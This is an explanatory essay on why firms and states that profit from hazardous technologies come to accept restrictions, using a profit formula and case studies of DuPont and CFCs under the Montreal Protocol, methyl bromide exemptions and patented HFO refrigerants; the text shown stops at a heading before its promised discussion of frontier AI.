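# When those who profit from a hazardous technology accept its restriction: CFCs, the American supersonic airliner, biological weapons and frontier AI

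## Who benefits, what counts as acceptance, and why consent might be given

Some technologies enrich or strengthen the people who control them while exposing others to harm. Companies profited from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that destroy the ozone layer, and from lead compounds sold as a petrol additive. Governments built biological weapons in the hope of a military advantage. States eventually restricted all three. Some of those who stood to lose fought the restrictions to the end, others came to accept them, and a few asked for them. Economists and political scientists have studied when those who stand to lose consent to restriction, mostly in environmental policy. The same question now arises over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

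A beneficiary is a firm, state, agency or workforce that gains from a hazardous technology and would lose by its restriction. Theory suggests that businesses with a lot at stake often get their way. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups organise badly because each member gains little from contributing and shares the result either way. The political scientist Melnick applies this reasoning to pollution, where the many scattered people who want clean air each gain only a little from it, while the cost of cleaning up falls heavily on a few companies. Coglianese, writing on the economist George Stigler's theory of regulation, adds that voters have little reason to learn about policy proposals and so cannot easily punish politicians who harm them, whereas firms give money to parties and candidates.

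Those who profit from a hazardous technology often, but not always, oppose its restriction. Political scientists use the term "entrepreneurial politics" for rules whose costs fall on a few and whose benefits spread over many. It is one of four categories in Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001). The name fits because somebody has to organise on behalf of the scattered winners, who will not organise themselves. This outside pressure explains how a rule can pass over the objections of those who profit from the technology, but not why they would stop objecting.

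### Support, silence and defeat

People tend to say that an industry "accepted" a restriction in three different situations: it supported the rule, by lobbying for it or endorsing it in public; it stopped resisting; or it resisted throughout and lost. Here, only the first two count as acceptance. A beneficiary that a legislature or court overruled has not accepted the restriction, even if it later complies fully.

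American rules on methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas wells and pipelines, show all three within seven years. Drahos, in *Breaking ranks* (2025), reconstructed the episode from company documents and 71 confidential interviews. The industry was defeated in June 2016, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised methane rules for new facilities despite opposition from trade associations. More than thirty companies had also opposed the rules or argued for weaker ones. When the Trump Administration moved to repeal the rules, twelve companies, ExxonMobil first among them, publicly supported federal regulation, while most of the industry backed the repeal. In 2021, with the Biden Administration all but certain to restore the rules, the American Petroleum Institute, the largest trade association, announced its support for federal methane regulation. Drahos attributes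 the change partly to a wish to be involved while officials wrote the details.

The Institute's endorsement in 2021 was therefore formally support, but in practice closer to an end of resistance. Companies can also hide their support for a rule. Under the Obama Administration a few companies favoured federal rules in private but said nothing in public, because they did not want to fall out with their peers. Drahos calls this "strategic opposition", the counterpart of the "strategic support" that a firm gives to a rule it dislikes. The most useful test of acceptance is what a beneficiary does when the pressure eases. Most of the oil and gas industry had backed the repeal of the methane rules under a sympathetic administration, which suggests that its support in 2021 owed more to the change of government than to a change in its views.

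### The decision as a formula

Suppose a restriction is on offer and a firm has to decide whether to back it. Let N be the firm's profit if nothing changes, R its profit under the rule on offer, and D its profit under some harsher rule. Let p be the chance that the harsher rule comes anyway if the firm refuses, and C any payment that the firm receives for agreeing. The firm backs the rule if

R + C > pD + (1 − p)N

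The left side is what the firm gets by agreeing. The right side is what it can expect if it refuses, which is the harsher rule with probability p and business as usual otherwise. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) uses the same condition, with costs in place of profits and no payment. In that paper, the firm signs an agreement with the regulator only if the agreed clean-up costs no more than p times the cost of the legislated standard plus (1 − p) times the cost of what the firm already does.

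Suppose N = 100, D = 20 and R = 60, with no payment. If p is the chance of the harsher rule, refusing is worth 20p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 80p. The firm prefers a guaranteed 60 only if p exceeds 0.5. In general the threshold is (N − R − C) / (N − D). A payment of C = 20 lowers it to 0.25. If there is no payment but the rule hurts the firm's rivals enough to raise R to 90, the threshold is 0.125.

If R + C is greater than N, the firm gains from the rule and will back it however small the threat. If R + C lies between D and N, the firm's consent depends on p, and it may withdraw that consent if p falls. Much of the oil industry might have done so if the 2021 rules had come to look doubtful. *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) sorts firms in much the same way, by whether a policy would help or hurt them and by how much regulatory pressure they perceive. It derives four strategies from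 the combinations, among them opposition, hedging and support.

Five conditions recur in the literature, and each acts on a particular term.

| Condition | Meaning | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Another product or capability that gives the beneficiary most of what the hazardous one gave | Raises R, and D too if the harsher rule would also permit the substitute |
| Side payment | Money, time or another benefit that a beneficiary receives in exchange for consent | Adds C |
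| Threatened rule | A harsher or more awkward restriction that the beneficiary expects if it refuses the one on offer | Sets D and p |
| Split industry | An industry in which some firms would gain, or lose much less than others, from the same restriction | Gives each firm a different R |
| Raising rivals' costs | Gaining from a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself | Raises R for the favoured firm |

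### Threats and substitutes

Economists have modelled the threatened rule most fully. In the model from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a single polluter and a regulator can always find an agreement acceptable to both, but how much the polluter cuts its pollution depends on how likely legislation is. The numbers above show why. At p = 0.3, refusal is worth 76 to the firm, so it will sign nothing that leaves it with less. At p = 0.8, refusal is worth only 36, so it will accept a much tougher rule. Consent alone is therefore weak evidence of restraint, since a beneficiary that faces little threat can agree to very little. Segerson (2018), a review of two decades of such work, cites several scholars who hold that voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat.

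Firms can also weaken the threat of legislation. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm moves before the regulator by voluntarily cleaning up a little. The regulator must make an effort to get a law through, and the more the firm has already done, the less a law would add. So the regulator tries less hard, p falls, and the firm negotiates under a weaker threat. This self-regulation leaves society worse off whenever a negotiated agreement follows, although it helps if the regulator can only legislate. The result depends on the assumption that the regulator's effort raises the probability of a law. If that effort affects the law's strictness instead, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare.

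A threat is less effective when there are many firms, because each can hope that the others' restraint will satisfy the government. Segerson and Miceli find that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

A substitute can make a firm more willing to accept a restriction. If it raises R from 60 to 80, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But a harsher rule may well leave the substitute on the market too. If that raises D from 20 to 40, refusal hurts less and the threshold goes back up to a third. A firm with a half-ready substitute most fears a rule that takes effect before the substitute is ready, so extra time can be worth as much to it as money.

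A firm that invents a substitute for a hazardous product risks a tighter standard, because it has shown the regulator that it can do without the product. Puller (2006) calls this the "ratchet" effect and notes that it discourages firms from innovating. But a firm that can comply more cheaply than its competitors may want the tighter standard, and so have a reason to innovate.

### Split industries and defecting leaders

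Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a firm can profit from a burden that raises its own costs. Their industry has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who take the market price as given. Suppose a rule adds 10 to the cost of each extra unit the small firms make and 3 to the dominant firm's average cost. If buyers hardly cut back when prices rise, the price goes up by nearly 10 and the dominant firm earns almost 7 more on every unit. If buyers would leave at the slightest increase, it gains nothing. Salop and Scheffman were writing about antitrust, and had in mind conduct that generally comes at consumers' expense. A leading firm's support for a rule does not prove that the rule is good, though a rule can both enrich the leader and protect the public.

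The effect should be strongest where a rule imposes costs that do not grow with output, such as monitoring equipment or a testing laboratory, because a large firm can spread them over more sales. Researchers who read through American lobbying reports write in ProMarket that they expect large and small firms to differ most on such rules. Firms of similar size can also disagree. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of why some companies support climate law, contrasts BP, which promoted the American cap-and-trade bill of 2009, with ExxonMobil, which was then denying the threat of climate change. It also contrasts Alcoa, an aluminium producer that had long argued for climate policy, with its competitor Noranda, which threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. A decade later ExxonMobil was the first company to speak up for methane rules, so firms in an industry do not always divide in the same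 way.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that, when firms are divided in this way, governments and campaigners should look for those that would gain from restriction and form what it calls coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Its model is DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, which went from opposing international limits to supporting them.

A firm like that is a defecting leader, meaning a leading firm or state that breaks with its peers and supports or practises restriction first. Its defection matters to the others because it raises p. Suppose p is 0.3 and most firms in the industry have R = 60. Refusal is worth 76 to them, so they resist. If the largest company endorses the rule and p rises to 0.55, refusal is worth only 56 and the same firms do better to give in, though nothing about their own business has changed. Some investors in the methane campaign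 understood this and, as one told Drahos, set out to "split the industry".

Companies that break with their industry to support regulation can face pressure and exclusion, which helps to explain why few do it. Companies that supported methane rules early said that other chief executives lobbied them to change their minds and that trade associations shut out firms that disagreed with the industry position. One executive said that many in the industry regarded defectors as "heretics". Since the same firms need to lobby together on tax, trade and many other issues, a company may well decide that one rule is not worth the quarrel.

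### Where the formula falls short

The inequality assumes that the rule on offer is final. Many of the oil executives Drahos interviewed did not believe it would be, and feared that any support they gave would lead to more regulation. If there is a one-in-four chance of the rule at R = 60 later being replaced by the one at D = 20, agreeing is worth 50 instead of 60, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Beneficiaries who distrust the regulator may therefore oppose a rule they would accept if they thought it was final.

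It also treats profit as a single sum, when a restriction usually costs money now and pays off later, if at all. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, find in data on American companies that those most exposed to short-term investors oppose climate policy more. Two firms with identical prospects can therefore disagree about a restriction because their owners give different weight to future profits. Interests can also conflict within a company. A rule that benefits the parent company may close the division that makes the hazardous product, and head office probably gets much of its information about the product from that division.

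Reputation is harder to classify. Drahos found that large oil companies worried that other firms' leaks were damaging the reputation of natural gas, and that by August 2019 investors with over $5.5 trillion between them were urging companies to support federal rules. Yet an executive at one company that supported the rules conceded that doing so had not moved much capital. It is better to limit R to money, because if it also included reputation and conviction, any decision could be said to satisfy the inequality after the fact. The test is then whether a beneficiary ever consented to a restriction against its financial interest. Executives have good reason to claim that their companies did. DuPont's executives said they had followed the science on CFCs, but Maxwell and Briscoe consider that account too simple.

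The terms mean something different for states. A government that gives up a weapon is weighing its security, and it fears its rivals' arsenals rather than a harsher law, since no legislature can impose one on it. The formula also assumes that a rule binds everyone, but a state that renounces a weapon must ask whether its rivals have done the same and whether it could find out.

The evidence comes from CFCs and the two generations of refrigerants that replaced them; leaded petrol; the American supersonic airliner, which lost its public funding in 1971; biological weapons, which the United States renounced and the Soviet Union kept making; and several restrictions that governments paid for. Almost all of these cases led to some restriction, so they are a poor guide to how often the same conditions failed to produce one. Frontier AI, where the outcome is still open, is discussed after these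 cases.

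## CFCs: DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. The gases do not burn, are barely toxic and cost little to make. General Motors developed them with the American chemical company DuPont, which sold them as Freon. Over the next four decades, DuPont and its competitors found other uses for CFCs, including as spray-can propellants, as the gas that expands plastic foam and as solvents for cleaning electronics. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by the mid-1970s DuPont held more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

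DuPont's conduct over the next twenty years falls into three phases. Until 1986 it led the industry's opposition to limits on CFCs. From 1986 to 1988 it supported international limits, though not a ban. In March 1988 it promised to give CFCs up, but went on making them for several more years while it brought substitutes to market. Business schools still ask their students why DuPont did not act sooner, as in INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026).

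### Opposition, 1974 to 1986

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs could destroy ozone. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the gases down, and the British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many ozone molecules. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at ground level, which causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

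DuPont had already invited the world's CFC makers to a meeting in 1972 on what became of their product, and nineteen companies later paid for at least $20 million of research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), an account by people who helped to run the later ozone treaty. In June 1975 DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". Both statements appear in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company's tactics. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy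 and employed more than 200,000 people.

Consumers and brands turned away from CFC spray cans before the government restricted them. Spray cans then accounted for about half of the damage CFCs were doing to ozone. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Gillette and others followed, and some advertised against the products they had abandoned. Almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. The change cost the spray-can makers little, because hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs, but it put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and DuPont had no replacement ready to sell them.

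The ban also showed DuPont how a purely national rule could hurt American producers. Without the spray-can market, American factories had too much capacity, and the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont's after-tax operating income from CFCs was about 1.6 per cent of sales between 1974 and 1979, and about 3 per cent in the early 1980s. Most European governments refused to impose a similar ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs to spray-can makers. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market.

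In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped to found a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. The lobby had little to do, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the new Reagan administration did not want more regulation. DuPont then stopped paying for research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more than CFCs. Judged by what it did when the pressure eased, DuPont had not yet accepted restriction.

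### The turn of 1986

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted a loss so fast or so large, and scientists argued for two years over whether industrial chlorine or a natural process caused it. Two months before the report, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs.

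In June 1986 Joe Steed, who managed environmental matters for DuPont's Freon division, and Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, reviewed the evidence for the company. They knew from industry data that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost spray-can sales, and that DuPont expected growth of several per cent a year to continue indefinitely. When they put continued growth into the atmospheric models, ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario. They recommended holding world production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

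Meanwhile, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, concluded that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont then did the same.

A freeze was milder than the 85 per cent cut DuPont had just been told to expect, but the company understood that fixing supply in a growing market would lead customers to look for substitutes. A manufacturer designing a new line of refrigerators would not commit to a gas it might be unable to buy in ten years.

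### What DuPont stood to lose, and to gain

CFCs were a marginal good for DuPont, meaning a product whose loss costs its makers and users little relative to their whole business. They brought in about $600 million a year. That was only 2 per cent of the company's revenue in 1987, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, and the profit margin was below average. At Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, CFCs made up 0.5 per cent of turnover.

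The substitutes seemed likely to earn better margins than CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that companies expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs. In 1987 an EPA team of experts from five countries estimated that they would cost only three to five times as much to make, when CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. These figures imply a production cost of roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram and a price of roughly $6.50 to $17.50. That would leave a healthy margin, although the estimates came from different people and the gap may only reflect disagreement between them. DuPont expected to sell less, but at five times the price a company can lose four-fifths of its volume and still take in the same revenue.

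Most users had little reason to resist, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If the refrigerant accounts for half of one per cent of the price of a refrigerator, a fivefold increase in the refrigerant's price adds 2 per cent to the total. Users worried mainly about timing, because they did not want a ban to make their existing equipment useless.

But nobody would pay these prices while CFCs remained on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on government restrictions. Making the new chemicals also required complicated processes and plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which small CFC makers could not afford. A ban would therefore also reduce competition, a case of raising rivals' costs. In 1988 the head of the Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market", measured by weight.

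### Why Americans wanted a world rule and Europeans did not

American producers had already faced a rule that restricted them but not their foreign competitors, and another looked likely. The formula from the previous section shows how this changed DuPont's calculation. Suppose DuPont earns 100 from CFCs if nothing changes, 40 under a rule that applies only in the United States, and 90 under a world rule that also binds ICI and Atochem. It should then back the world rule if it thinks the chance of the American rule is above about 17 per cent. Steed and Fay thought the American rule was almost certain.

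The same threat did not work on ICI, which could expect to gain customers abroad if American regulation hurt DuPont and left Europe alone. In an invented example, ICI earns 100 if nothing changes, 110 under an American rule and 80 under a world rule. It then does better to refuse a treaty, however likely the American rule is. This changes only if the United States also shuts out foreign CFCs and products that contain them. If those restrictions would reduce ICI's 110 to 60, it should sign a treaty once it thinks the American rule and the restrictions together are more than 50 per cent likely. The possibility of American trade restrictions was real, and it gave European producers a reason to prefer a treaty.

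European companies suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a rule that would let it exploit its lead. By early 1987 they had reluctantly accepted the idea of limits on world production, but only at levels that allowed some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, and Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as obstructive even after the signing. The British and French governments backed their producers, and ICI was Britain's largest industrial company. DuPont supported the treaty only because American officials could assure it that no provision would give the Europeans an advantage.

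### The 1987 treaty and its limits on trade

On 16 September 1987 twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halved it in steps by the end of the century. It also froze consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. The EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont had wanted a transition of twenty to thirty. The compromise was milder than the domestic rule DuPont feared.

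Without further provisions, a country would have gained by staying out of the protocol. It would have benefited from an ozone layer that others paid to protect, kept cheap CFCs for its own industry, and perhaps attracted factories from companies seeking to escape the limits. The negotiators addressed each of these advantages.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions first targeted countries that made CFCs. In its original form, UNEP's *Article 4* required every member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members by 1 January 1990, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Producers in non-member countries therefore lost their customers in member countries.

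Non-members that bought CFCs lost suppliers. From 1993, developing countries that had joined the Protocol could not export CFCs to non-members. For industrial countries, the Protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-members, according to the text in the East German law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). If a member made 100 tonnes, imported none and sold 20 to a non-member, its consumption would count as 80 tonnes before 1993 and 100 afterwards. If its limit was 80, it would have to either stop the export or supply its own users with 20 tonnes less.

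That left countries that made refrigerators, air conditioners or cars. Members agreed to draw up, within three years, a list of products containing CFCs, and to ban imports of those products from non-members a year after the list took effect. A non-member with cheap CFCs could still use them in its own refrigerators, but it could not sell those refrigerators to most rich countries.

Many factories in poorer countries depended on exports. Companies that studied Thailand's use of ozone-depleting solvents found that 80 to 90 per cent went into export goods made by multinationals. Each country that joined the treaty also made it harder for the rest to stay out, because the outside market shrank and lost its remaining suppliers. The treaty's negotiators exempted non-members from the trade restrictions if they showed they were meeting its limits. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement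 Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the work of the economist Scott Barrett, who thinks climate negotiators, having struggled with free riders, can learn from the treaty.

It is difficult to say how much the trade limits achieved alone, because developing countries also received a ten-year delay and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund. The limits also protected companies in member countries that had to give up cheap CFCs, because competitors in non-member countries could no longer undercut their expensive substitutes.

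### The decision of March 1988 and the tightening that followed

In February 1988 a group of American senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise and asked it to stop making CFCs. Heckert, by then chairman, refused on 4 March. He repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence did not call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. The models had predicted losses on that scale only in the distant future. McFarland and Steed recommended an end to production, and within a week, by Maxwell and Briscoe's account, senior management had agreed and announced the decision.

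The announcement angered customers who had long been DuPont's political allies and owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs. Falkner credits it with changing the terms of the negotiations, since governments could no longer say that a complete phase-out was impossible when the largest producer had accepted one. DuPont aimed to finish by 2000. Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, and in April 1989 promised to finish by 1995. Because Germany's largest producer had promised to finish sooner than its competitors, the German government could press Britain and France to go faster.

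Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. DuPont had encouraged the EPA in 1991 to speed up the timetable, and it planned to stop production in 1994. Then American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that used CFCs, and the government asked DuPont to continue for another year. DuPont did, which annoyed environmental groups that remembered its 1975 promise.

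The new business was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall that producers made from scarce CFCs, and in 1990 it set limits on HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do much less damage to ozone. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. Electronics companies moved away from their solvent, CFC-113, without waiting for a chemical replacement. Some changed to water-based cleaning, and others redesigned production so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. CFC-113 had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and world consumption of it fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15 per cent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to the fluorinated gases that companies like DuPont sold.

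### Did substitutes come first?

The usual explanation for DuPont's change of mind, that it had found something else to sell, is only partly right, because DuPont had found a substitute chemical but was not yet selling it. Jehn, for example, writes in a recent essay on the treaty that the producers accepted restrictions only after substitutes were found. DuPont identified HFC-134a, a gas that does almost no harm to ozone, as a replacement for its main refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, but it was still not selling any in 1986.

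| Use of CFCs | What users could buy in 1986 | What was only a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and sticks, which American brands had sold since the 1970s | Nothing essential |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioning | Nothing that would replace the main CFC in existing equipment | HFC-134a, which went into commercial production around 1990 and which American carmakers planned to adopt in 1994 |
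| Foam | HCFC-22, which still damages ozone | Official approval of HCFC-22 for food packaging, which came in 1988 |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Nothing that makers would accept | Natural solvents and water-based methods, the earliest of which AT&T announced in 1988 |

DuPont's research spending also rose after the treaty. Falkner reports that the company spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, although other figures suggest only $3 million to $4 million a year. DuPont revived the programme in 1986 but spent little by its own standards until 1988, when spending rose to over $30 million. In 1989 it spent over $45 million. Toxicity testing, which was required before a new refrigerant could be sold, began in earnest when producers pooled the work in late 1987 and early 1988. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial quantities of HFC-134a before 1993. A year later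 DuPont said that it would begin production by the end of 1990. Before the gas had passed all its regulatory reviews, carmakers gave producers further confidence by jointly announcing that they would adopt it.

Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, argues that technology and regulation advanced together. In 1977 Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act a presumption that the government should act on ozone even while the science was uncertain. Regulators began with uses for which cheap alternatives existed, and the prospect of further rules encouraged companies to look for more alternatives, which made the next rule easier to pass. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called this a "chicken-and-egg situation". DuPont applied for more than twenty patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after the signing of the Protocol.

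The circle stopped once, between 1981 and 1985, when DuPont had the chemical and the patent but no reason to use them, and let the research lapse. DuPont resumed the research when the ozone hole and the EPA made regulation likely. Having a substitute in the laboratory was evidently not enough to make the company ask for regulation. But it did allow DuPont to say in 1986 that replacements could be ready in about five years, and after the industry conceded this, governments found it easier to demand them.

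### Profit, science or the threat of law?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont acted for profit, since the substitutes promised to be a better business than CFCs. But a DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the March 1988 decision in the week it was made, and Heckert said that the company acted as soon as it had hard evidence.

The timing partly fits Heckert's version. If DuPont had simply wanted a faster phase-out for commercial reasons, it is hard to see why he would have written to the senators on 4 March to refuse one. But the new findings did not oblige DuPont to act, and most of the companies that used CFCs saw the same report and kept arguing that the 1987 treaty was strict enough. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont knew the panel's findings would speed up regulation anyway, and that one of its vice-presidents warned colleagues that competitors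 would take the credit if it waited. They think the company had really made the decision in 1986.

In 1986 DuPont, ICI and Atochem had access to the same science but took different positions, which closely followed their commercial situations. Commercial interest therefore explains much of the disagreement between companies. But DuPont held the same patents in 1981 and 1986 and reached opposite conclusions. In those five years the state of the ozone layer and the likelihood of an American rule had changed. The profit motive was present throughout, so it cannot explain why the company moved when it did, except that in 1981 no government was offering the world rule that would have made substitutes profitable. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political pressure and scientific knowledge as well as economic incentives.

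The effect of public alarm is harder to judge. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the image of a hole in the sky moved politicians in a way that a slow decline could not. Pielke points to a poll taken around the end of 1987, in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff. Both could be right if the hole alarmed officials, scientists and campaigners more than it alarmed voters. Consumers had boycotted spray cans in 1975, before the hole was discovered.

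Patent expiry, a popular explanation for DuPont's support of the treaty, can be set aside because the original patents on CFCs had expired in the 1940s. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, remarked in 1990 that the industry supported the treaty because its CFC patents had run out, and others have said that DuPont wanted a ban because they were about to. DuPont's officials denied that patents played any part. At most, the lack of patents helps to explain why CFCs had become such a poor business.

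### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers pump into the soil to kill pests before they plant strawberries and tomatoes. Governments brought it under the Protocol in 1992. Scientists advised that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other step still available. The United States, the largest producer and user, used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40 per cent of the world total. About half of the American total was used on tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California.

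The producers of methyl bromide fought its restriction. They included Great Lakes Chemical in the United States, Dead Sea Bromine in Israel, and Atochem, which had accepted limits on CFCs once it had substitutes to develop. No producer had a substitute for methyl bromide to sell, so none stood to gain from a ban. Producers also sat on the treaty's technical committee for the chemical. Governments had at first kept CFC makers off the equivalent panels, but those companies had proved helpful once they were let in. The methyl bromide producers and many users instead pressed the committee to report that there were no alternatives.

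In 1997 governments agreed that industrial countries would phase out methyl bromide by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with exceptions for "critical uses". A government that wanted to keep a use of CFCs had to show that it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide it was enough that losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption", and the government requesting the exemption could judge this itself. Jehn considers this criterion so vague that lobbyists could use it to delay the ban by years.

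The technical committee had reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses. The other governments still allowed the United States nearly 10,000 tonnes for 2005, when the ban was due to take full effect. In 2007 American exemptions came to more than 5,000 tonnes, against 700 for the European Union, and by 2009 they made up over 90 per cent of the world total. Economists disagreed about the harm a ban would do. Research partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission found that American growers would lose sales to other regions, while other economists calculated that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs they claimed.

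The trade limits did little against this kind of resistance. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) banned imports of methyl bromide from non-members, ten years after negotiators had written the same rule for CFCs. But the ban penalised only countries outside the treaty. The United States was a member, so American growers could keep using the chemical with their government's help. In 2003, when other governments resisted American requests, the American delegation warned that a refusal could destroy domestic support for the treaty.

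The growers were also in a weaker position than the users of CFCs. A refrigerator maker had to pay slightly more for its gas and could expect its competitors to pay the same. A Californian strawberry grower competed with China, by then the world's largest producer, which used very little methyl bromide. The grower therefore could not count on raising prices to cover the cost of changing methods. That cost fell on a few people who knew exactly what they stood to lose, and no large company would profit if they switched. The exemptions can be seen as a side payment in a bargain, which gave the growers extra time instead of money.

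The lack of a new chemical does not always lead to this result. Fire-protection engineers had no perfect replacement for halons either, yet industrial countries ended production in 1994, two years before CFCs. Andersen and colleagues explain that 90 per cent of halon emissions came from testing equipment and training crews, which users could largely stop, and that engineers could draw on large existing stocks for real fires. Halon users led the change, including the person responsible for phasing it out in the US Air Force and the chair of the committee that set American fire-protection standards for it.

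## HFCs and HFOs: patent holders who wanted the next restriction

HFC-134a, which replaced DuPont's main CFC in refrigerators and cars, contains no chlorine and so does not destroy ozone, but it is a strong greenhouse gas. Its global warming potential (GWP), the warming that a kilogram causes over a century relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide, is 1,300, compared with 10,200 for the CFC. The switch therefore helped the climate, but demand for cooling kept growing, and emissions of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family that includes HFC-134a, rose steeply in the 2000s. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) estimates that HFCs offset about a tenth of the climate benefit of the Montreal Protocol. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed extending the Protocol to HFCs.

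Unlike DuPont in the 1970s, the leading American HFC producers supported restricting their own product, and they already held patents on its successors, HFOs.

### A cheap gas and a patented one

HFCs had become a poor business for the companies that developed them. About half a dozen producers patented HFC-134a in the late 1970s, but none claimed a patent on using it. As more producers entered the market and the patents on making it expired, the price fell. By 2017 it was $6 to $8 a kilogram, only about double the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs when the Montreal Protocol took effect. China became the largest producer, and American companies brought two anti-dumping cases against its exports of HFC-134a.

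Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) resemble HFCs but have a double bond between two carbon atoms, which makes them break up quickly in the air. HFO-1234yf has a GWP below 1. Carmakers use it in air conditioning in place of HFC-134a, and chemical companies blend it with HFCs for use in buildings and shops. According to *Refrigerants* (Booten, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020), the American industrial company Honeywell holds the most patents on HFO-1234yf, followed by DuPont and its successor Chemours. DuPont spun off Chemours in 2015, and Honeywell spun off its refrigerant business as Solstice Advanced Materials in 2025.

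Some of Honeywell's patents covered the use of the gas in car air conditioners. Nobody had patented that use of HFC-134a. Competitors can get around a patent on a manufacturing process by finding another way to make the chemical, but a patent on its use keeps them out of that market however they make it.

In 2017 carmakers were paying $75 to $80 a kilogram for HFO-1234yf, about ten times the price of HFC-134a. *HFO-1234yf* (Sherry, Nolan and colleagues, 2017) puts the long-term cost of producing it at $13 to $39 a kilogram, before profit. That would leave a margin of $36 to $67, although the first plants were small and probably cost more to run. A typical car needs 0.5 to 0.7 kilograms, so its refrigerant cost roughly $38 to $56 instead of $3 to $6, and few carmakers would have paid that without a rule.

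### Three rules that created the demand

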